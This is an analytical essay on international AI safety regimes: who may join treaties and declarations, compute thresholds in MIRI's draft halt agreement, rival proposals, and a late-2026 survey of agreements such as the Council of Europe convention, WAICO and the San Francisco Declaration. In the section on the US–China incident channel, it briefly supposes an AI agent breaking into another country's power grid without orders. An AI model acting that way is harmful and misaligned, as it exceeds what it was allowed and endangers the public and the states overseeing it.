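# International AI Safety Regimes: Who Belongs to Them and Whom Their Rules Bind

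## What has to be decided, and the terms for it

An international AI safety regime is a set of rules on dangerous artificial intelligence, accepted by a group of states, together with the bodies that run those rules. A regime can rest on more than one text. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, and on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. AI has nothing comparable so far. Anyone who wants to build such a regime must decide early which governments and companies it will cover, because AI work moves easily between countries. Code crosses borders in seconds, researchers take jobs abroad, and a company can rent computers on another continent. A rule that stops a dangerous project in one country achieves little if the project can restart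 in a country without the rule.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These are guesses by people who want a halt. They also cover only the time needed to reach today's best systems, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far those systems are from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

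Activity outside an agreement can also weaken it more gradually. In a post on states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI points out that members could secretly move research to unmonitored countries, that a few relocating experts could matter a great deal in so small a field, and that firms without safety costs could undercut firms that bear them.

How much gaps in a regime's coverage matter depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, one project outside the rules cancels the restraint of all the others. If the worry is unsafe AI products on the domestic market, a rule that covers most developers removes most of the harm, and a few holdouts are tolerable. Much of the disagreement about membership comes from disagreement about which of these dangers we face.

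### Four questions that run together

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". MIRI's later post argues that the agreement can work without worldwide adoption. That looks like a contradiction, but the first claim concerns where the rule has effect and the second concerns who joins. A coalition that controls the supply of AI chips might restrain a country that never signed anything. Four questions need separate answers:

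- **Who may join?** A treaty can be open to every state or only to a named few. Its drafters also have to decide what to do about governments that others do not recognise, and whether companies can hold any kind of membership.

- **Who must join for the rule to work?** This is a question about power and technology. For a limit on AI training, the answer turns on who has the chips, the factories and the leading developers.

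- **Where, and over whom, does the rule reach?** A member might have to police only its own territory, or also its citizens abroad and foreign firms that rent its data centres.

- **What do outsiders owe?** A non-member may face heavy pressure to follow a rule without having any legal duty to do so. Members' duties *towards* outsiders, such as a promise not to sell them chips, are something else again, since the members have accepted those themselves.

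A regime built on chip controls could hardly work without Taiwan's cooperation, yet Taiwan may be among the hardest places to admit. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI processors. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and inviting it might keep China away.

### Treaties, declarations and the people they bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the treaty that sets the main rules for treaties. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the test that matters most in practice, which is that the participants must have intended to create legal rights and duties. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio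 Declaration is a statement of aspirations.

A political declaration sets out shared aims without creating legal duties, and governments often choose the word "declaration" for that reason. States endorse a declaration rather than ratify it. By late February 2026, 40 states had endorsed "Pathways to Action", the outcome document of a summit on military AI, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. An endorsing government that later ignores the document may face diplomatic consequences, but it has not broken a treaty. The contents of a declaration can become binding over time, though. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may now bind states as customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law.

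Joining a treaty usually takes several steps, and a state's duties change along the way. Suppose Canada helps to negotiate a treaty on AI training and its foreign minister signs the text. Canada is now a **signatory**. Some treaties bind on signature alone, but if this one requires ratification, Canada is not yet bound by its rules. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes such a signature as an expression of willingness to continue the process. Canada must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Rushing to finish a forbidden training run between signing and ratifying would arguably be such an act.

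**Ratification** is the formal act by which Canada then accepts the treaty as binding. Canada becomes a **party** only once the treaty is in force. The text normally sets the conditions for that; if it sets none, the treaty takes effect when every state that negotiated it has consented. If the treaty or its members allow it, a country that took no part in the negotiations can join later by **accession**, which has the same legal effect as ratification. All other states are **non-members**, which treaty law calls third states, whether they refused, were not invited or failed to qualify.

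Writers on AI often use these words loosely. MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft calls the members "signatories", where the draft uses "Parties". This does no harm in a blog post, but in a real negotiation it would blur the difference between a government that has accepted the rules and one that has only signed.

Treaties bind states, but companies develop most advanced AI. To bind a company, a party to the treaty has to use its **jurisdiction**, its legal power to make and enforce rules over places, people, companies or effects. Usually the treaty obliges the state, the state passes a law, and the law binds the laboratory. If no party has jurisdiction over a laboratory, the treaty's rules do not reach it. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, it covers each party's entire territory. Under the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so a government that joins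 a treaty and then fails to get the required legislation through parliament is still in breach.

### Training compute, and why chips leave a trail

Inspectors cannot measure "dangerous AI" directly, so drafters look for a stand-in that they can count. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP) and is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations *per second*.

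The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision that the MIRI draft uses for its count. If the chips run at half that speed, a thousand of them need about 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and sixteen need four years.

That arithmetic explains much of the MIRI draft. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires clusters more powerful than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities. A forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would take too long. But 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so the limit on cluster size does much less to stop people from doing smaller runs without approval. To stop that, the regime would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

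The drafters also had to decide what counts as training. Their definition covers any process that adjusts a model's internal parameters, including fine-tuning a finished model. Further training of existing models has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, since a developer could otherwise start from a powerful model and improve it.

Compute is traceable because it needs hardware. Anyone can copy an algorithm for free, but AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) takes thousands of them. Their supply chain also depends on only a few companies. According to MIRI, American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips; TSMC fabricates almost all of them in a couple of plants; and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American one dominate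 the supply of the fast memory the chips require. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their buyers. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues propose searching for them through supply records, electricity use, mandatory reporting and espionage.

This approach has two serious weaknesses. The first is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a result that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which sixteen H100s could do in under three weeks. A fixed threshold would therefore let through increasingly capable models, so the MIRI draft restricts some AI research as well as large training runs, and allows its thresholds to change. The second weakness is political. *Superintelligence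 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether anyone could verify limits on superintelligence and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring required.

Choosing a threshold also decides, in effect, whom the rules cover. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. A threshold at that level would bring universities in many countries into the regime. A threshold a thousand times higher than MIRI's ban would affect only a few very large developers.

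### Three draft agreements

Three proposals cover these choices in enough detail to compare. No government has adopted any of them, and each is based on a different view of the danger.

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the MIRI draft, dated November 2025. They belong to the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They want to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition and control its decisions, and other states would join later. The coalition could use trade limits, and force as a last resort, against projects outside it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that,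 so unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. The four writers call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for it. The agreement would give up useful AI, restrict research and open sensitive facilities to inspectors, which will seem a very large sacrifice to readers who put the risk far lower or expect safety research to keep pace with the technology.

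The middle-powers proposal starts from the possibility that Washington and Beijing will not lead. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, attributes it to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. "Middle powers" here means states that can neither compete seriously in the race to superintelligence nor stop the superpowers on their own. They would form a coalition and press everyone else, superpowers included, to accept a verification system such as the one in the MIRI draft. The proposal adds its own rules on when the agreement takes effect, on trade penalties and on self-defence. It warns of extinction, but it also relies heavily on a second danger, that whoever first automates AI research will gain an ever-growing lead and eventually be able to dominate everyone else. A middle power that believed this would have a selfish reason to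 take part. Leicht grants that the proposal is honest about what it would take to constrain the superpowers from outside, and he considers it unworkable for that reason. He argues that it offers no way to back out and that each member would gain a lot by defecting. The proposal itself acknowledges that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach.

"Intelsat for AGI" is a plan to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under shared control. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill reposted under his own name as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that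 states founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had preferred Intelsat to the Manhattan Project as a precedent because AGI, like satellite communications, would have mainly commercial uses.

The joint project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Other governments and large companies could invest, but only countries would vote, with voting power tied to investment. MacAskill worries about losing control of AI, but also about a single country, including the United States, alone controlling superintelligence and sliding into dictatorship. He hopes a joint project with a near-monopoly would be able to slow down at the dangerous moments. He presents the note as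 work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

Under Forethought's proposal, members would need the project's permission to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP without permission under Forethought's threshold, but it would exceed MIRI's limit a hundredfold.

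## Who is in today's AI agreements and who is not

The three draft agreements are only proposals, but since 2023 governments have endorsed about a dozen weaker texts on AI, and some of their choices are hard to reconcile. Kenya helped found a network of government AI-testing bodies alongside the United States, then helped found a new organisation in Shanghai alongside China. The United States refused to endorse a summit statement in Paris in 2025 but endorsed its successor in New Delhi a year later. Most of these commitments require very little of a government, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept a stricter agreement.

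### How to take stock

An inventory of AI agreements should record each agreement's legal force, who may join it, who has joined, how far they have gone in joining, and which leading AI states are missing. Among leading AI states, the United States and China matter most because they are home to most frontier developers. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also matter for a regime that relies on chip controls.

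Endorsement counts need dates because the lists grow over time. When governments met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 to discuss military AI, 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed the outcome document, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which relays a Reuters report. The RSIS count of 40 dates from later that month, so both figures can be right.

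What counts as a member also varies. The European Union, which has 27 member countries, can join some treaties as a single party. The UN's scientific panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, so no state is a member.

In early December 2026 the position was as follows.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who may join | Who has joined | Leading AI states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
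| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, not yet in force | Council of Europe members, the EU, and outside states that helped to draft it; others later, by invitation | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified (October register) | China, India, South Korea; the United States has signed but not ratified |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Agreement founding an intergovernmental organisation | Any willing government, according to a Chinese official in 2025 | 29 founders, including China and Russia | United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India |
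| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Political declaration | Partners in the US-led Pax Silica initiative | 10 states | China; the Netherlands and Germany expected to sign |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | Technical cooperation without a treaty | Governments that the members admit | Ten founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States | China |
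| Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers | The G7, and others through a Friends Group | Friends Group began in 2024 with 49 countries and regions | China |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Political declaration | Summit guests | 28 states and the EU | Neither superpower |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Political declaration | Summit guests | 27 states and the EU | China |
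| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Political declaration | Summit guests | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | Political declaration | Summit guests | About 90 countries and organisations | Neither superpower |
| "Pathways to Action" on military AI (February 2026) | Political declaration | Summit participants | 35 states at the summit, 40 by late February | United States, China |
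| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI (2025) | General Assembly resolution, with no duties on AI development | Panel: appointed experts. Dialogue: every UN member | Dialogue open to all 193 members | None formally |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political understanding | The two governments | United States, China | Everyone else |

### Texts that both superpowers can accept

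The United States and China appear together in only four rows of the table, and nothing in those four obliges either government to change how its companies build AI. At the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley, both governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risk. China did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul, and the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris. All three joined the New Delhi declaration, which was limited to voluntary initiatives and put more weight on access to AI than on its dangers.

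The United States and China, whose participation matters most, do not always endorse agreements on military AI, even when the terms are weak. Both endorsed the call to action from the first military AI summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the 2024 text without China, and neither endorsed the 2026 text, although it has no legal force and asks mainly for human accountability and clear chains of command. Gamereactor attributes many governments' hesitation to strained relations between the United States and its European allies and to a fear that restraint would leave a country behind rivals who accept fewer limits.

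Two other groups in the table require less of their members than their names suggest. The testing network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's members compare methods for testing models, which could be useful to a future inspectorate, but a government that joins does not promise to act on a bad test result. The Hiroshima process addresses companies more than states. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies can report on how they follow it. Countries in the Friends Group express support for this but take on no duty to make their companies comply.

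The UN General Assembly created the AI panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. It scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. There was no consensus in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 experts, with 117 states in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence about AI risks for everyone, but the vote suggests that the United States might not accept an assessment it disliked.

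### A treaty with 21 signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, followed by a wait of more than three months, so even enough ratifications in November could not have brought it into force by December.

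Of the 20 states, 15 belong to the Council. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. EU countries are not listed separately because the EU itself signed. Its declaration on ratifying applies the convention, within the EU's powers, wherever the EU treaties apply. The list therefore has 21 entries but covers 47 countries in at least some respects. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are the only Council members that are neither on the list nor in the EU.

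Under the convention that the Council of Europe (2024) published in September 2024, only Council members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft it may sign. Once it is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers can invite others, but only with the unanimous consent of the parties. China, India and South Korea did not help draft it, so they cannot join today, and later a single party could keep any of them out. Reports have made joining sound easier than this, as when Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed* (2024) repeated the Council's assurance that any country would be eligible if it committed to the rules.

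*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly, "easy to sign, harder to keep"), a 2026 Hungarian article from Portfolio, draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain why governments have been slow to ratify the convention. Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", a binding treaty that for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting rights-based AI rules, and it can put off the parliamentary votes, legal checks and new laws that ratification may require. Enough ratifications would also create a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how members apply it but could not punish them. The article suggests that governments may be wary of such a body limiting their choices while competitors accept no similar limits.

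Ratification was easier for the EU, the only party to ratify, because it can carry out most of the convention through the AI Act it had already passed. This partly supports Jimoh's reading. But a two-year delay is not unusual for a treaty, and the other governments may intend to ratify but have more urgent things to do.

The convention is a poor base for limits on dangerous AI research because it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Negotiators can still use it as evidence of how readily governments sign and ratify a binding text on AI. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU all signed it in the first six months, but only one of them had ratified it after two years.

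### Ten signatories and twenty-nine founders

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Xinhua report mentions no limits on what members may build and no date on which the agreement takes effect.

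Four months later, on 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It is part of Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted the full text, which calls on the signatories to treat the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on topics from AI adoption to security. Since September 2026, official American texts have used "super intelligence" where others use "AI", and a footnote to the declaration notes that the two terms mean the same thing for some participants.

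The declaration concerns theft, smuggling and disruption. It has no provisions for slowing development or testing models, so it is an AI safety agreement only in a loose sense. It matters to a safety regime because the same states could later use the same controls on chips to enforce a limit on training. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, are key to the supply chain but are not among the ten.

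Pax Silica's funding is less settled than its membership. The State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that money Congress had approved or how much had been spent.

The ten San Francisco signatories are:

- Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

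The most complete list of Shanghai founders in the press comes from an unlikely place, the car and technology site behind Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. By region, it gives:

- **Africa (10):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia.
- **Asia (12):** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan.
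- **Europe and Latin America (7):** Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela.

None of the ten is among the 29. This result depends on a press list and still needs checking against an official one, which would also show which of the two Congos signed. The total does add up. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian founders and names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That makes 28, and Nicaragua is the twenty-ninth. Xinhua's report names only Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia besides China, and all of them are on the list.

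More countries may since have joined the San Francisco side. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week. The Bureaucracy Times article published on 3 December still lists ten names, but it is datelined 17 November, so it would not show later signatures. None of the three countries is a Shanghai founder, so the overlap would still be zero if they signed.

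On its own, the lack of any shared members is weaker evidence of a split than it seems, because ten countries drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would include no Shanghai founders nearly one time in five. Better evidence comes from who convened each group and from how neighbours and partners joined different ones. Oman went to Shanghai, while Qatar and the Emirates went to San Francisco. Singapore and Malaysia are on different lists. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa are WAICO founders, but India, the other large member of the BRICS group of emerging economies, signed with the Americans.

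Countries from both groups endorsed earlier texts. Nine of the ten San Francisco signatories (all except Qatar) endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as did four of the Shanghai founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya). The Council of Europe convention, by contrast, shares four signatories with San Francisco (Israel, Japan, Britain and the United States) and none with Shanghai. Serbia, as a Council of Europe member, could join both the convention and WAICO, but has so far joined only WAICO.

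Nothing published about either group bars a country from belonging to both, and a government that wanted good relations with both superpowers might still try to join both. Anyone drafting a regime that needs to include countries friendly to each superpower would have reason to talk first to the states that have kept ties to both. Kenya, which has a seat in the testing network, is the clearest example.

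### Two accounts of exclusive groupings

Each government presents its own group as open. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after its announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity. China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming "closed, exclusive groupings", she added, as paraphrased by VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster. At the Shanghai conference that launched WAICO, Xi Jinping argued that AI should benefit more countries and not remain under the control of a few. When China first proposed WAICO, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

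When the US State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance to apply pressure. It also said it did not intend to isolate any country. A source who spoke to Korea JoongAng Daily pointed out that the declaration never singles out China, and described the project as trusted countries building supply chains together. But the newspaper itself wrote that the pact was widely seen as a bloc meant to exclude China.

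The Americans are right that the text does not name China, but China can still tell that it has not been invited. The text refers to "hostile actors", "non-market policies and practices" and "aligned partners", and contains no procedure for governments to apply. It was also signed days before Trump was due to meet Xi.

Ma promised open membership before there was an agreement, and only the admission clause of the signed text could confirm that promise. Even an organisation open to all can mainly serve the state that founded and hosts it. No G7 country is among the founders. That may reflect their suspicion of China more than any barrier to joining, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

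Comparing the two groups on openness is also slightly misleading, because they do different things. A group that shares technical standards loses nothing by admitting every state, but protecting chip technology from theft would be pointless if the members included states suspected of stealing it. A regime that limited dangerous training would need both rules open to every state and hardware controls run by the few states that make the hardware.

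### What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

The United States and China have kept talking to each other while they recruit other countries. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel accompanies a regular exchange on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House calls this exchange the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

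The channel is meant to let each government warn the other about a serious AI incident before a misunderstanding becomes a security crisis. For example, an AI agent from one country might break into the other's power grid without orders. The channel was not working by mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems.

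Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official summary promised greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had not yet published its account when the article appeared. Afterwards Trump said both leaders wanted "at least" minimal safeguards on AI. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

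Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his words alongside Xinhua's version, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two statements are compatible, but Xinhua's is an aspiration about AI in general, while Bessent's would be a rule about armed forces. That rule would be broader than the affirmation by President Biden and Xi in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a joint text, a third country could not tell which version holds, and neither government has much to cite if the understanding fails.

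Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The three governments issued a joint "Declaration of Peace" on strategic stability, supplies of oil products and reform of the United Nations, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. AI was not among its main subjects, but Putin told reporters that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI to prevent security threats.

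The United States had tightened its chip restrictions days before the summit, Bessent confirmed that limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China would stay, and China was threatening countermeasures. The leaders were due to meet again in December. The Shenzhen meeting is modestly encouraging for the MIRI draft, which depends on the United States and China leading a coalition together, because both presidents now say in public that AI needs safeguards. But they have not said which ones, and their officials had not yet activated the warning channel agreed two months before.

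### Countries that belong to very little

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives. These were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G20's AI principles, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

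That number is still cited, but it describes 2024. It also measured whether countries took part, not whether they were bound, since the advisory body treated helping to draft the convention much like endorsing a declaration. The body left out regional initiatives.

WAICO has made the biggest difference. About twenty of its founders, including Laos, Lesotho and Cuba, were on none of the seven lists, so their membership alone would bring the 118 down to just under a hundred. The New Delhi declaration reached further, with roughly 90 endorsements. Every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue, so by the loosest standard none is excluded any more.

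A stricter count includes only the three instruments that define a group of signatories and give them continuing work to do together: the convention, WAICO and the San Francisco Declaration. They cover 82 countries, counting the EU's 27 members through the Union's signature, which leaves 111 of the UN's 193 members in none of them. This figure is not comparable with 118, because the instruments are different, but it suggests that the growth since 2024 has come mostly from forums that place no obligations on those who attend.

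Many of the 111 countries have so little computing power that a limit on frontier training would barely affect them for now. Mexico, Nigeria, Turkey and Vietnam are harder to ignore. The designers of a compute limit would worry about Saudi Arabia first, because it is buying advanced AI chips in large numbers and has signed none of the three agreements.

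## The idea of an international society and who was let into it

Saudi Arabia's chip purchases affect other countries whether or not it signs anything. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, distinguished between states affecting one another and states sharing rules. The book is the best known of the English School, a group of theorists who study the rules and customs that states share without a world government. Bull wrote that states form an **international system** once they have enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, that each has to take the others into account. They form an **international society** when they also see themselves as bound by common rules and share in running common institutions. Bull counted diplomacy, international law, the balance of power and even war, so far as rules governed it, among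 those institutions.

Two states that only spy on each other and arm against each other belong to one system, but they need not share any rules. Whether a state is dangerous to others is therefore separate from whether it is a member of their society. Lesotho has no frontier developer, but it is a founding member of WAICO, the organisation launched in Shanghai. A government that hid a large training cluster could endanger every other country without having accepted any rule against doing so. If the members of a regime refused to admit that government, they would change its legal position, but it would still have its chips. If they admitted it, the danger would remain, but their inspectors might gain access.

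The English School has a third term, world society, which *System, Society & the World* (Murray, 2013) explains as the sphere of individuals and organisations other than states. AI companies belong to this sphere, while governments make the treaties on the danger these companies can create.

### How much the members have to agree on

Bull also asked how far the agreement among members has to go. In a 1966 essay, "The Grotian Conception of International Society", he contrasted two answers. **Pluralists** think states can agree only on a minimum, such as respecting each other's independence, keeping treaties and limiting violence. **Solidarists** think states can also act together to enforce the law against a state that breaks it. Bull sided with the pluralists. He thought there was little evidence for solidarity, and that overly demanding rules could damage the modest order states already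 had.

Later writers broadened solidarism to include human rights and justice for individuals. Barry Buzan, a leading figure in the school, treats pluralism and solidarism as ends of a spectrum from thin to thick sets of shared rules. Wheeler and Dunne, in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will*, argue that Bull himself came to find his theory morally inadequate and sketched a more solidarist one in his last years.

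The original version of the distinction is more useful for an AI regime because it separates agreement on values from agreement on enforcement. The MIRI draft requires very little agreement on values. Its members could disagree about democracy, religion and markets as long as they agreed that nobody should build superintelligence. But they would have to inspect one another and act together against a violator, by force as a last resort, which is the kind of solidarity Bull doubted.

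The nuclear record suggests that states can agree on a treaty even when they share few values. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s while opposing each other almost everywhere else, because neither wanted many more nuclear powers. The record gives more support to Bull's doubt about enforcement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its arsenal.

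### The standard of civilisation

Bull and the former diplomat Adam Watson argued in *The Expansion of International Society* (1984) that European states worked out rules of sovereignty, law and diplomacy among themselves, then carried them to the rest of the world as European power spread. Governments elsewhere gained entry to the society of states as they accepted its rules. After 1945, dozens of former colonies joined and used its own principles of sovereignty and equality to challenge Western dominance.

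Gerrit Gong studied the entrance requirements in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). From treaties, diplomacy and the writings of nineteenth-century lawyers he reconstructed five tests. To count as "civilised", a state had to:

- protect basic rights, such as life and property, and freedom of travel, trade and religion, above all for foreigners;
- have an organised bureaucracy that could run the country and some capacity to defend it;
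- follow international law, including the laws of war, and keep courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike;
- maintain permanent channels for diplomacy;
- conform broadly to the customs of "civilised" society, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and the burning of widows.

The criteria were less clear in practice than this list suggests. Nobody ever codified them, as Buzan (2014) points out in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, and the usual yardstick was whatever form of government prevailed in Europe at the time. So a candidate could not know exactly what would satisfy its judges, who could also change their minds.

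Governments that failed the standard had to accept "unequal treaties". The most common term was extraterritoriality, under which foreign consuls, rather than local courts, tried their own nationals for crimes. Many treaties also capped the tariffs the weaker country could charge.

The Ottoman Empire shows that entry could depend only loosely on the tests. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, the European powers declared that the Ottoman government could take part in the public law and "concert" of Europe, the great powers' system of consultation. Shortly before, the sultan had issued an edict promising equal treatment to his non-Muslim subjects. But the Crimean War had also just ended, and Britain and France, which had fought on the Ottoman side, wanted the empire to survive as a barrier to Russia. Even after the treaty, foreigners in the empire kept their consular courts. The Western powers gave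 up those privileges only in the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923, after the empire had ceased to exist. The idea of "admitting" the empire in 1856 was also strange because European rulers had exchanged envoys and signed treaties with it for some three centuries.

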